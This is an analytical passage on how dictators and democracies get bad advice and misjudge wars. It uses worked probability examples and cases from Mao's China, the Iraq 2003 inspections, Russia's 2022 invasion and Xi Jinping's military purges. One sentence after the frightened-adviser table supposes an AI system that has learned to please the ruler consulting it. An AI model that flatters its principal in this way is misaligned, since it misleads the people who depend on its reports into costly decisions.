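Suppose that half the wars a leader considers would end in a quick victory and half would not. An honest adviser, who sometimes makes mistakes, recommends war in 90% of the winnable cases and 20% of the unwinnable ones. A frightened adviser, who knows the leader wants to fight, recommends it in 95% of the winnable cases and 80% of the unwinnable ones. The table shows each adviser's recommendations over 200 decisions, 100 of each kind.

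| | Honest adviser | Frightened adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Winnable wars he recommends | 90 | 95 |
| Unwinnable wars he recommends | 20 | 80 |
| Chance of victory when he recommends war | 90 of 110, or 82% | 95 of 175, or 54% |
| Chance of victory when he advises against it | 10 of 90, or 11% | 5 of 25, or 20% |

The leader began with a 50% chance of victory, so he learns almost nothing from the frightened adviser's recommendation. If he follows it every time, he fights 80 unwinnable wars instead of 20 and wins only five more of the winnable ones.

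A leader who knows that his adviser is frightened can allow for it. In the earlier example, a leader who would probably lose office after a defeat needed a chance of victory above 55% before he would fight. He would act on the honest adviser's recommendation to fight and ignore the frightened one's. But if he mistakes the frightened adviser for the honest one, he thinks his chance is 82% when it is really 54%. He then expects to gain 5.4, in the units used earlier, when he should expect to lose 0.1. A dictator who would barely suffer from defeat needed only a 25% chance, so he would fight even if he knew his adviser was frightened.

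Rulers can easily make this mistake because frightened advisers hide their fear, and those who privately disagree look the same as those who agree. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI system that had learned to please the ruler consulting it.

### Why a ruler might prefer incompetent advisers

The obvious remedy is to appoint able people and reward them for honesty. Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Put­in Invade Ukraine?*, explain why a perfectly rational dictator may decide against it. In their model, a challenger can overthrow the ruler when the regime is vulnerable, unless the ruler adopts a strong but costly policy. The ruler appoints a lieutenant to find out whether the danger is real. Every lieutenant notices real danger, but a less competent one also gets false alarms. When a lieutenant sees a warning sign, the chance that it is genuine is:

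*q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − θ))*

Here q is the chance that the regime is vulnerable, and θ is the lieutenant's competence, from 0 to 1. If q is 20%, a fully competent lieutenant (θ = 1) knows that any warning is genuine. If θ is 0.5, only one warning in three is genuine.

The lieutenant can betray the ruler by hiding the warning. If the danger is real, the ruler falls and the challenger rewards the lieutenant. If the alarm is false, the ruler survives and punishes him. Suppose loyalty earns a wage of 1 and punishment means a loss of 6. A competent lieutenant can tell when betrayal will succeed, and then any reward above 1 tempts him. A less competent one has a two-in-three chance of being punished and would need a reward above 15. The ruler can therefore make betrayal less likely by hiring someone who cannot tell when it would work.

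Repression worsens the advice a ruler gets over time. It makes a challenge less likely, but a ruler who has repressed his opponents can expect the same treatment if they win. He therefore cares more about loyalty and appoints less competent people. Egorov and Sonin predict that, as a result, dictators often begin with able subordinates and gradually replace them. They acknowledge exceptions such as Francisco Franco, who brought in competent economic reformers almost twenty years after winning the Spanish Civil War.

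The theory explains poor judgement better than overconfidence. In the model, a loyal but incompetent lieutenant raises false alarms, which lead the ruler to pay for protection he does not need. That could describe a war against an exaggerated threat, but it does not explain why a ruler would think his army was much stronger than it was. Explaining that requires something more like the frightened adviser. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), a co-author of an earlier paper on the same trade-off called it a "toy model" that illustrates how such regimes work but is often impractical for exact forecasts.

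### Armies designed to prevent coups

Coup-proofing extends the same trade-off to the whole army. Rulers divide their forces under rival commanders, promote relatives and members of their own ethnic group, and move officers before they can build a following. They may also discourage units from training together, because troops could use the same coordination skills in a coup. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge found that dictatorships that organise their forces this way fight badly. Saddam Hussein loosened some of these controls late in his war with Iran, when defeat seriously threatened his rule, and parts of his army then fought much better.

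Coup-proofed dictatorships often start conflicts, even though their weak armies ought to make their rulers cautious. Jost (2024) argues in *Bureaucracies at War* that coup-proofing also makes it harder for a ruler to see how weak his position is. A general who owes his post to personal favour has little reason to report that his division cannot fight, and an officer from a rival force may have no way to check. This could help explain why, in the data described earlier, bosses and strongmen start more disputes than democracies and lose more of their wars.

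### Officials who falsify figures

Researchers can seldom see secret military reports, so the best evidence of false reporting comes from economic statistics. In 1958, Mao Zedong demanded impossible increases in China's harvests as part of the Great Leap Forward, his campaign for rapid industrial growth. Local officials, afraid to object, invented the increases, and their superiors exaggerated the figures further. The reported grain harvest was 50% above the real one, according to *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2019). The government sold grain abroad that its own people needed, and about 30 million of them died in the famine.

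Two decades earlier, Stalin had claimed a Soviet population of 168 million, but the 1937 census counted 162 million. He punished the accurate count by having census officials shot or sent to Siberia. A new census in 1939 produced a figure of 171 million.

Satellites now offer a way to look for less dramatic falsification. Night-time light tends to grow with the economy, and governments cannot easily fake what a satellite records. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, tested whether the same growth in light goes with more reported economic growth in autocracies than in democracies. In simplified form, the comparison is:

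*reported GDP growth = (a + b × autocracy) × growth in light*

If autocracies report honestly and light has the same relationship to income everywhere, b should be zero. If a is 0.3 and light grows by 10%, a democracy would report income growth of 3%. If an autocracy with the same increase in light reported 4%, the extra percentage point would be a sign of exaggeration.

Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. An earlier study, *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth* (Magee and Doces, 2015), used the same kind of evidence and estimated the exaggeration at 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year.

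The method's weakness is that light and income may be related differently in different countries for reasons other than manipulation, such as latitude, access to electricity or how late people stay up. When Chan and colleagues allowed the relationship to differ for every country, they got much smaller estimates of manipulation than those in Magee and Doces or a 2018 draft of Martinez's paper. In *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (2024), Gibson, Kim and Li found that the relationship also changes with the period, the satellite and the size of the area. In the United States, light has declined while the economy has grown. Gibson and colleagues also reanalysed the study that made the method popular among economists. They found that changes in light accounted for 21% of the variation in GDP within countries over time, compared with 77% in the original study.

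Some of this criticism applies less to Martinez than to other users of the data. The older satellites he relied on blur small areas together, but *Lost in Translation?* (2025), a review of economists' use of such images, explains that this matters less for national totals. Martinez also accounted for many differences between countries and found a larger gap when governments had more reason to exaggerate. The draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), lists years of low growth, the run-up to elections and the period after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid. A country's latitude is fixed, so it cannot explain why the gap grows at these times. The exaggeration is therefore probably real, though the figure of 35% is much less certain.

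Democracies falsify figures too. Greece reported its 2009 public debt as 115% of GDP, then revised it to 127%, and the figure reached 145% by the end of 2010. Argentina's statistics office reported inflation of around 10% in 2011, when independent estimates were at least 25%. Across 132 countries, Chan and colleagues found that support for the government rose by about 0.5% after growth was overstated by 1%, but only in democracies. Leaders have a reason to hide a bad economy when voters can remove them for it.

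None of these national comparisons shows who is deceiving whom. A ruler who lies to the public can still make an informed decision about war if he knows the true figure, but not if his officials have lied to him. China probably has both kinds of falsification. An observer told Fortune (2025) that local officials exaggerate growth to win promotion. In 2024 the government approved a law to hold local governments responsible for statistical fraud. Senior leaders who distrust the official figures can look for better ones. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, reportedly preferred to follow rail freight, electricity use and bank loans when he was a provincial official.

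China's growth figures may also have become more accurate. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) builds an alternative measure from industrial output, retail sales, property data and other countries' exports to China. By that measure, growth fell by five percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while the official rate barely moved. The two have agreed closely since 2020. However, the alternative measure takes its long-run trend from the official data, so it could not detect an exaggeration of the same size every year. The Bank of Finland's research institute estimated that growth in 2025 was about one percentage point below the official 5% (quoted in Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives*, 2026).

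Leaders have fewer ways to check military reports than economic ones. They can catch a false growth figure by comparing it with electricity use, but they have no comparable way to check whether an untested missile force would work or whether a foreign population would resist an invasion.

### Agencies that do not share information

Officials can also mislead a leader without lying, because each agency sees only part of the problem and has its own interests. Jost calls the rules for bringing the agencies' information to the leader *national security institutions*. In an *integrated* system, diplomats, military officers and intelligence officials all take part in the leader's deliberations and can see and challenge one another's information. In a *siloed* system, each agency reports to the leader but cannot check what the others report. In a *fragmented* system, the leader keeps the agencies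 out of his decisions, so their officials have little reason to look for information he will not use.

Jost (2023) argues in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* that officials in a fragmented system shape their reports to fit the leader's existing beliefs. Agencies in a siloed system shape theirs to suit their own interests, because no rival is there to contradict them.

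Leaders choose these systems despite knowing some of the costs, because well-informed officials can embarrass them, turn other politicians against them or help to overthrow them. Jost expects leaders to integrate their agencies only when they do not feel threatened by them. Those who do feel threatened tend to choose silos when they also face serious foreign dangers, and fragmentation when their survival depends mainly on domestic politics.

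To test this, Jost recorded how leaders in 152 countries organised their advice from 1946 to 2015. Governments have failed to achieve their aims in more than half of the international crises they have started since the Second World War. Those with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start a crisis and fail than those with siloed or fragmented ones. Nearly two in five leaders changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another, most of them years after taking power.

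The book's most important result for comparing regimes is that institutional design predicted decisions in crises better than regime type did. Mastro (2025), reviewing the book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, considers this the main contribution of its statistical work. Some dictators run integrated systems and some elected leaders run fragmented ones, so knowing who is present when a leader decides is a better guide to his judgement in a crisis than knowing whether he faces voters.

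Leaders do not choose their institutions at random, however, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. An insecure leader may shut out his officials and also gamble on a war to save himself, as Goemans thinks Galtieri did. The war could then fail because the leader was desperate, and better advice might have changed nothing. Jost also measures success rather than peacefulness. The honest adviser in the table still recommends 110 wars out of 200, and a well-informed aggressor may choose weaker victims.

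### Bad advice in dictatorships and democracies

China offers a useful comparison because Mao ruled it under two systems. In 1962, when he feared an invasion by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, he still had an integrated system, and Jost finds that it helped him judge American intentions correctly. By 1969 he had cut himself off from officials whose loyalty he doubted. That March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island. Mao expected a sharp blow to make Moscow ease its pressure on China, although some of his diplomats privately doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe. Soviet forces struck back, and Moscow hinted at a nuclear attack. Much besides China's institutions had changed since 1962, but because Mao's regime was personalist in both years, personalist rule alone cannot explain the difference.

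The problem continued after one-man rule ended. Mao's successors still distrusted the bureaucracy and kept the system fragmented. In February 1979, China invaded Vietnam, which had overthrown China's ally in Cambodia. Chinese forces suffered heavy losses and withdrew within a month, and Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for another ten years. Jost attributes the mistake partly to leaders' confident assumptions, which no other agency could test. He studied China's crises from 1949 to 2012 and found that faulty institutions helped explain most of the country's miscalculations, under both personalist and collective leaders.

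In 1999, Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved an army plan to seize mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons a year earlier. Pakistani diplomats knew that other governments were unlikely to tolerate the operation, but Sharif had no effective way to weigh the army's advice against what they knew. Pakistan withdrew under pressure from the United States after about two months of fighting. Jost traces Pakistan's bureaucratic silos to the constant threat of a coup, and the army did overthrow Sharif that October.

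Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, made a similar mistake while leading a secure democracy. From 1961 he set up military posts in territory that China also claimed, believing that China was unlikely to retaliate. Defence officials feared that their troops could not hold the posts, but Nehru had given these officials little say in his decisions. China attacked in October 1962 and defeated India within weeks. Casler and Jost found in *Lost in Transmission* (2025) that the same kind of disorder can also garble a government's messages to its rivals. India later created a National Security Council, and Jost credits the integrated system that developed around it with helping India avoid similar errors in its 2001–2002 crisis with Pakistan.

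The United States moved in the opposite direction. Dwight Eisenhower made agencies argue their cases in front of him at the National Security Council. Lyndon Johnson, who feared that dissent among officials would endanger his domestic programme, preferred informal Tuesday lunches with a few advisers. Before he escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965, several official war games had predicted that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Mastro sees a similar danger in the second Trump administration, where a president focused on domestic politics has weakened agencies whose expertise he appears to find threatening.

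These cases show that neither elections nor a free press guarantees that a leader will hear inconvenient advice. They are less useful for comparing how often different regimes go wrong, because Jost chose them to show how his theory works. The punishments officials feared also differed in severity, from losing influence or a job for contradicting Johnson to losing their freedom or their lives for displeasing Mao during the Cultural Revolution.

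### When better advice would not help

Mastro's first objection to Jost is that leaders often receive good advice and discount it. People fit new information into what they already believe, and leaders tend to trust vivid personal impressions, such as those from meeting a rival, over an analyst's count of the rival's weapons. Johnson's case supports her, since George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against escalation in writing and in person in 1965, and Johnson escalated anyway.

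A strong prior belief can outweigh the advice of even an adviser whom the leader trusts completely. If the leader in the earlier example starts out 90% sure of victory and the honest adviser opposes the war, the leader should lower his estimate only to 53%, so he will still think he will probably win.

Mastro also objects that officials may not know the answer themselves. Jost's cases suggest that the relevant information existed somewhere in the government but didn't reach the leader. Before a war, however, information is usually incomplete, and experts interpret it differently. An honest adviser who knows little might recommend war in 60% of winnable cases and 50% of unwinnable ones. When he recommends war, the chance of victory is 55%, so his advice is about as useless as the frightened adviser's. More discussion between agencies would expose some errors, but it can't provide facts that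 no agency has, and in a crisis the leader may have to decide before the agencies finish arguing.

### Russia's decision to invade Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is often cited as proof that dictators hear only what they want to hear, and the public record supports part of that account. Russian columns advanced on Kyiv from several directions, airborne troops landed at an airfield just outside the city, and riot police travelled with some of the leading forces. By early April the Russians had abandoned the whole Kyiv region. The planners almost certainly expected resistance to collapse quickly, because an army that expected a long fight would hardly have sent riot police so far forward.

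On 21 February, three days before the invasion, state television showed Vladimir Putin asking members of his Security Council one by one about recognising two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of the foreign intelligence service, suggested giving Western governments a last chance. When Putin pressed him, he stumbled and said he supported making the regions part of Russia. Putin told him that was not the question. The scene is good evidence that Naryshkin was afraid of giving the wrong answer, but it doesn't show what he had told Putin in private, and Putin may already have made his decision.

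Putin could have learned from published sources that the invasion might fail. On 3 February, Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, warned in a Moscow newspaper's military supplement that Ukrainians would not welcome Russian troops and that air and missile strikes would not win the war quickly. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, had published an appeal against war a few days earlier. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether Putin read either piece, or whether serving officers made the same case to him.

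Most of the direct claims about what Putin's advisers told him come from his opponents or from anonymous sources. In late March 2022, American and British officials said that his advisers were afraid to tell him the truth. They were describing what he was told about the war after it began, which is weaker evidence about the advice that led to it. In August, The Washington Post reported that polls conducted before the invasion for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had found many Ukrainians ready to resist. If that is correct, the information existed inside the Russian state, as Jost's theory would predict, but either did not reach Putin or did not persuade him.

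Other evidence points to Putin's own beliefs and aims. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and a leader who believed that would expect little resistance whatever his spies told him. Reuters reported in September 2022 that his envoy, Dmitry Kozak, had told him as the war began that Ukraine would agree to stay out of NATO. According to the report, Putin rejected the deal because he wanted more territory. The Kremlin denied it. If Reuters was right, at least one adviser brought him an alternative to war.

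American officials made much the same mistake about Ukraine's army, warning in early February that Kyiv could fall within days of a full invasion. General Scott Berrier, who ran the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had been wrong to doubt the Ukrainians' will to fight. American analysts had no reason to fear Putin, so fear cannot fully explain Russian overconfidence.

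Egorov and Sonin built their theory to explain this invasion, so the invasion is not an independent test of it. They compare it with other disasters, including Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Argentina's seizure of the Falklands, whose failure they call highly predictable. But Weisiger, as described earlier, considers the Falklands a reasonable gamble. A list of disasters also leaves out the times when the same sort of decision worked. Putin later said he decided to take Crimea in 2014 at the end of an all-night meeting with four colleagues. Russia seized it within weeks with very few deaths, which probably made him more confident about attacking the rest of Ukraine eight years later.

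## What other states can see of a closed government

Foreign governments usually know less about a rival than its own leader does, but they still have to judge what weapons it has, whether its threats are serious and whether anyone inside it could stop a war. If they guess wrong, a closed state can end up in a war even if it was not planning to attack.

### When suspicion is enough to start a war

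Suppose a government suspects that a rival is secretly building a nuclear weapon. It can wait, or it can fight a *preventive war*, which means attacking now to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. Facing an armed rival would cost it 100, and a preventive war would cost it 30. If q is the chance that the weapon is real, waiting has an expected cost of 100q, so war looks cheaper when:

*q > cost of preventive war / cost of facing an armed rival*

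Here the threshold is 30%. A government that puts the chance at 40% expects to lose 40 by waiting and 30 by fighting, so it attacks, even though it thinks the rival probably has no weapon.

The calculation assumes that the war would succeed. If an attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the programme, its expected cost would be 30 + 50q, and the threshold would rise to 60%. Secrecy can also discourage an attack. If there were a 20% chance that the closed state had hidden chemical weapons that would add 200 to the cost of a war, the expected cost of fighting would rise from 30 to 70, and the threshold from 30% to 70%. A closed state makes its rivals both more suspicious and more afraid of fighting it, and which effect is larger depends on what they think it is hiding.

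In this example the rival has already decided whether to build the weapon. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model that decision too. If other states could see every weapons programme as it began, a weaker state would know that starting one would bring an attack, so it would not start one and there would be no war. But if it can build in secret, it may hope to finish before anyone notices, and its rivals have little reason to trust its promise not to try, because they could not catch it breaking that promise. They may then attack without conclusive evidence, sometimes against a state that has built nothing.

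Autocracies seem to attract more attacks on their nuclear programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied such attacks between 1941 and 2000, including ones that governments seriously considered but did not carry out, and found that highly autocratic states were more likely to be targets. But there were few attacks to study, and the attackers may have been more worried about what an autocrat would do with the weapon than about what he was hiding.

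An attack can also make a programme harder to see. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency's inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

### Iraq before the 2003 war

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and let inspectors oversee their destruction. The inspectors soon uncovered a nuclear programme much larger than Western intelligence agencies had realised. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed most of the banned weapons it had not declared. Because no inspectors were present and Iraq kept few records, it lost the best way of proving that the weapons were gone.

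Iraq then kept lying about what it had once owned. It did not admit to an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995, and it revealed much of the detail only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered the old weapons destroyed, which was largely true, but by then few foreign officials would believe anything Iraqis said about weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return for almost four years.

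Debs and Monteiro argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed how American leaders judged this uncertainty. The Bush administration lost confidence that its intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time and feared that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the government should treat even a 1% chance of such a disaster as a certainty. In the example above, a war that caused a loss of 30 would be worth fighting at a 1% chance only if an armed Iraq would cause a loss of more than 3,000, thirty times the loss assumed there.

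Saddam agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, and they began work in November. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, reported better cooperation but many unanswered questions about old stocks, and said he needed some more months. The United States invaded on 20 March.

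A clean inspection is more reassuring when the inspectors were more likely to find a real programme. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a programme exists, and inspectors find nothing. If they had a 50% chance of finding a real programme, the government's estimate should fall only to 33%, still above the 30% threshold. If they had a 90% chance, it should fall to 9%. American officials thought a police state could hide a great deal from inspectors, so a clean inspection proved little to them.

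American officials also read evidence of compliance as evidence of concealment. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council a recording of two Iraqi officers discussing the removal of the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, which he presented as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. Researchers who later studied captured Iraqi records for the American military concluded that orders like this one were part of a real effort to make sure nothing incriminating remained.

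The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to look for weapons of mass destruction after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 but wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. He also kept the truth from his own commanders. Some of his senior generals were surprised when he told them, about three months before the invasion, that Iraq had no such weapons.

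North Korea had a real nuclear programme, but the United States did not invade. Debs and Monteiro explain that North Korea could bombard South Korea with conventional artillery, so a war would have been far more damaging. A North Korean bomb would also have changed less, because Washington already had few military options there. If a war would do 80 units of harm to the United States and an armed North Korea only 60, war is the worse choice even if Washington is certain that the programme exists.

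Debs and Monteiro were criticising David Lake's work on the war, which he blamed on bias and self-deception on both sides. He pointed out that states are always uncertain about each other, so uncertainty alone cannot explain why this war happened. Debs and Monteiro replied that uncertainty was worse in some cases than in others, and mattered most where the expected losses from war looked small and the feared weapon looked decisive. Lake wrote on the blog The Duck of Minerva that their article was an important addition to the theory.

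The timing of the war supports Lake more than Debs and Monteiro. Uncertainty about Iraq's nuclear programme was shrinking in March 2003, so a government worried mainly by uncertainty had good reason to give the inspectors their extra months. Removing Saddam had been American policy since 1998. In October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau had also disagreed with the other agencies' view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The administration badly underestimated the cost of the war, in which nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis died. If the war's true cost in the example was 80 rather than 30, the threshold was 80%. Iraq's secrecy and past lies made the case for war plausible, but for war to happen, American leaders also had to overestimate the danger and underestimate the cost.

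### Making a threat believable

States can avoid some wars by telling each other in advance what they would fight over, but a leader who is bluffing makes the same threats as one who is not. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that audience costs, the penalties a leader faces at home for backing down from a public threat, help to solve this problem. Suppose a leader would lose 3 by fighting over an island and nothing by quietly giving it up. He would give it up. But if he has publicly promised to defend it and would lose 4 at home by backing down, he would rather fight. A rival who understands this will believe the threat and may leave the island alone.

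This works only if the rival knows that the leader could be punished for backing down. A rival that sees no sign of this will take the threat for a bluff and stand firm, and the leader will fight a war that neither side wanted. A hidden audience is therefore more dangerous in a crisis than no audience, because the leader is committed to his threat and the rival doesn't know it.

Fearon expected democracies to be better at sending such signals. Weeks argued in 2008 that most autocracies can send them too, provided that insiders can act together against the leader and dislike backing down, and that foreigners can see these insiders might punish him. She looked at whether the targets of threats and military moves responded with force, reasoning that they would resist less if they believed the other side. Democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies, though personalist regimes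 did worse.

In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser questioned whether earlier studies had measured credible threats. They pointed out that the usual data contain few explicit threats, and that a target that does not fight back has not necessarily given in, which is a problem for Weeks's test as well as for earlier ones. When they used data on demands backed by a threat of force, democracies were no more likely than other states to get what they demanded.

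In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined particular historical crises and found little sign of the mechanism. Leaders usually avoided clear commitments to keep their options open. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether it matched an earlier threat, and they could be angry about a national humiliation even if nobody had made a threat. Autocrats who received threats did not seem to think much about whether a democratic leader would suffer at home.

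Defenders of the theory can reply that leaders who fear punishment avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so historians rarely see anyone punished. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. Survey experiments do find that people think less of a president who makes a threat and backs down than of one who stays out of the dispute. The penalty is probably real, but it is a small part of how governments judge each other. Secrecy therefore hurts closed governments less than Fearon's argument suggests.

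Closed governments have other ways to send signals. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that China does so by permitting or preventing nationalist protests, which are hard to stop once they have grown. The authorities let crowds attack American diplomatic buildings in May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They prevented protests in April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and released the American crew after eleven days.

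### When secrecy helps leaders back down

If publicity makes it harder to retreat from a threat, retreating from a private threat should be easier. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, and President Kennedy privately promised to take American missiles out of Turkey. His brother told the Soviet ambassador that the promise had to stay secret. Kennedy could then give up the missiles without appearing to have traded them, and most Americans did not learn of the bargain for years.

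Israel used silence in a similar way after a preventive attack in September 2007, when its aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building. Israeli leaders said nothing in public because they thought Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would find it easier not to retaliate if nobody forced him to admit what had happened. Assad said the planes had hit an unused military building, and he did not strike back.

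A government that controls the news can more easily conceal its military losses. When Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley in June 2020, India soon announced that 20 of its men had died. China gave no figure for eight months and then acknowledged four deaths. By keeping its losses quiet, Beijing probably avoided some public pressure for revenge.

In these examples, the two governments knew most of the important facts and kept them from the public, whereas the secrecy that led to war in Iraq in 2003 kept the facts from a rival. Hiding facts from the public can be useful, but a ruler who can hide a retreat also has less to fear from starting a quarrel he may have to abandon.

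### Messages that officials garble

A leader's honest warning may reach other states in a form he did not intend. Casler and Jost call these errors *transmission noise* and attribute them to the division of labour inside the sending government. Diplomats, soldiers and spokesmen all deal with foreigners, and each may misunderstand the leader or reword his message. If a message passes through three offices and each has a 10% chance of changing its meaning, it has a 73% chance of arriving intact.

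Casler and Jost expect less noise in diplomatic messages when leaders and officials share information, because officials then understand what the leader wants and the leader can check what they have sent. Using sources from six countries, they compared India's negotiations with China in 1962, before India began to reform its institutions, and with Pakistan in 1965, after the reforms had begun. Two cases from one democracy can show how messages go wrong, but not how often this happens in democracies and autocracies.

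Other states can sometimes make sense of a muddled message from an open government by following its press and parliament, but they have less to check it against when the government is closed. In January 2011 the Chinese air force tested a new stealth fighter on the day that Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, met President Hu Jintao in Beijing. Gates came away thinking that Hu and the other civilians in the room had not known about the flight. If he was right, the military had acted without telling its civilian leaders. If he was wrong, Hu had approved a deliberate display of strength. A foreign government would want to respond very differently to each.

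### Who could stop Xi Jinping?

Weeks classifies post-Mao China as a machine, which implies that insiders could restrain its leaders, but outsiders can rarely see who has power over whom. In May 1989 Zhao Ziyang, then the head of the Communist Party, told the visiting Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that the party had decided eighteen months earlier to refer its most important questions to Deng Xiaoping. Deng no longer sat on the Politburo, so foreign analysts who had studied its membership and formal rules could not have learned from them that the party still deferred to him.

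The historian Joseph Torigian argues that Deng and his rivals used personal prestige, damaging information and control of the army to fight for power after Mao's death, and that party rules and votes counted for little. If so, China was never as secure an example of collective rule as Weeks's label suggests, and Xi inherited weak constraints.

There is strong evidence that power has become more personal since then. In October 2022, four years after the presidential term limit ended, Xi took a third term as party leader and filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies, none of them an obvious successor. In October 2026 the party's Central Committee endorsed "Xi Jinping Thought on Party building", according to the communique published by the Chinese military's news website, 中国军网 (*中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报*, 2026). *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party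 discipline* (ABC News, 2026) reports that observers widely expect Xi to win a fourth term in 2027.

The clearest change is in the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and had seven members in 2022. In August 2026 the authorities removed two more members, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, which left only Xi and one other active member, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). That other member, General Zhang Shengmin, made his career in military discipline and joined the Politburo in October.

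The purge extends well beyond the commission. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in February 2026 that China had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022 (reported in Li, *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*, 2026). The party elected 205 full members to the Central Committee in 2022, but only 162 attended its plenary session in October 2026 (People's Daily, *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee*, 2026). Death, illness and unfilled seats could explain part of that gap.

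The answers to several of Weeks's eight questions now point towards personalism. Xi appears to control the security forces personally, high office depends heavily on his favour, and he has broken up the normal military hierarchy. A coder would have good reason to reclassify China from a machine to a boss regime, one of the types more prone to start disputes.

The removals are weaker evidence about why Xi acted or how secure he feels. State media said that the two generals' cases involved "exceptionally large sums of money", according to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026). Two days later, The New Indian Express reported in *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026) that the army's own newspaper had described them as a political threat. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a corrupt officer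 can also have his own following. Zhang Youxia's father had fought alongside Xi's, and many analysts had considered Zhang a close ally of Xi. His removal shows that Xi can remove almost anyone, but continued removals may also suggest that Xi fears his generals.

The purge's implications for Taiwan are also unclear. An army that has lost its senior commanders is poorly placed to attempt a difficult invasion soon. But Zhang Youxia had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam and Liu Zhenli in later border clashes, which made them two of the few serving generals with combat experience. Their successors, knowing what happened to them, may be reluctant to tell Xi that an invasion would fail. The purge therefore probably makes a war less likely in the next year or two, but a badly judged one more likely later.

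Analysts have to infer Xi's intentions from indirect signs. They compare the wording of party documents, note who is missing from meetings, and study promotions, military exercises and satellite photographs. These methods work best for detecting physical things. In 2021 American researchers using commercial satellite images found more than 100 unannounced missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen. They could not tell from the images whether Xi wanted the missiles for deterrence or as cover for a war over Taiwan.

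Even secret intelligence may not reveal a leader's intentions. William Burns, then the director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi Jinping had ordered the army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade. That November, according to an American official, Xi told President Biden that he had no such plan, but Xi would have had reason to say so whether or not it was true.

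### How much inspection a state can afford

If a leader's intentions are hidden, his rivals can still try to count his weapons. But admitting inspectors to reassure other states can be dangerous for a closed state, as Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, and what they see may help an enemy attack.

Suppose inspectors would need access to 40% of a state's military sites to verify a treaty, and an enemy who had seen 60% of them could plan a crippling strike. Any level of access between those figures would allow a safe agreement. If the enemy acquires more accurate missiles and can do the same damage after seeing 30%, no level of access is both enough to verify the treaty and safe for the state. The two governments might then be unable to agree even if both want to disarm.

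Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. The bombing in December 1998 hit suspected weapons sites and also units that protected Saddam, and the next month newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on his security services. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had no weapons to hide. Debs and Monteiro's account needs this addition to explain why a disarmed ruler might refuse the full access that would prove he had disarmed.

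Soviet leaders made the same calculation when they were weak. In 1955 they rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal, which would have let each side photograph the other's territory from the air. Soviet secrecy and boasting then helped persuade many Americans that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own. In 1961 American satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a few such missiles.

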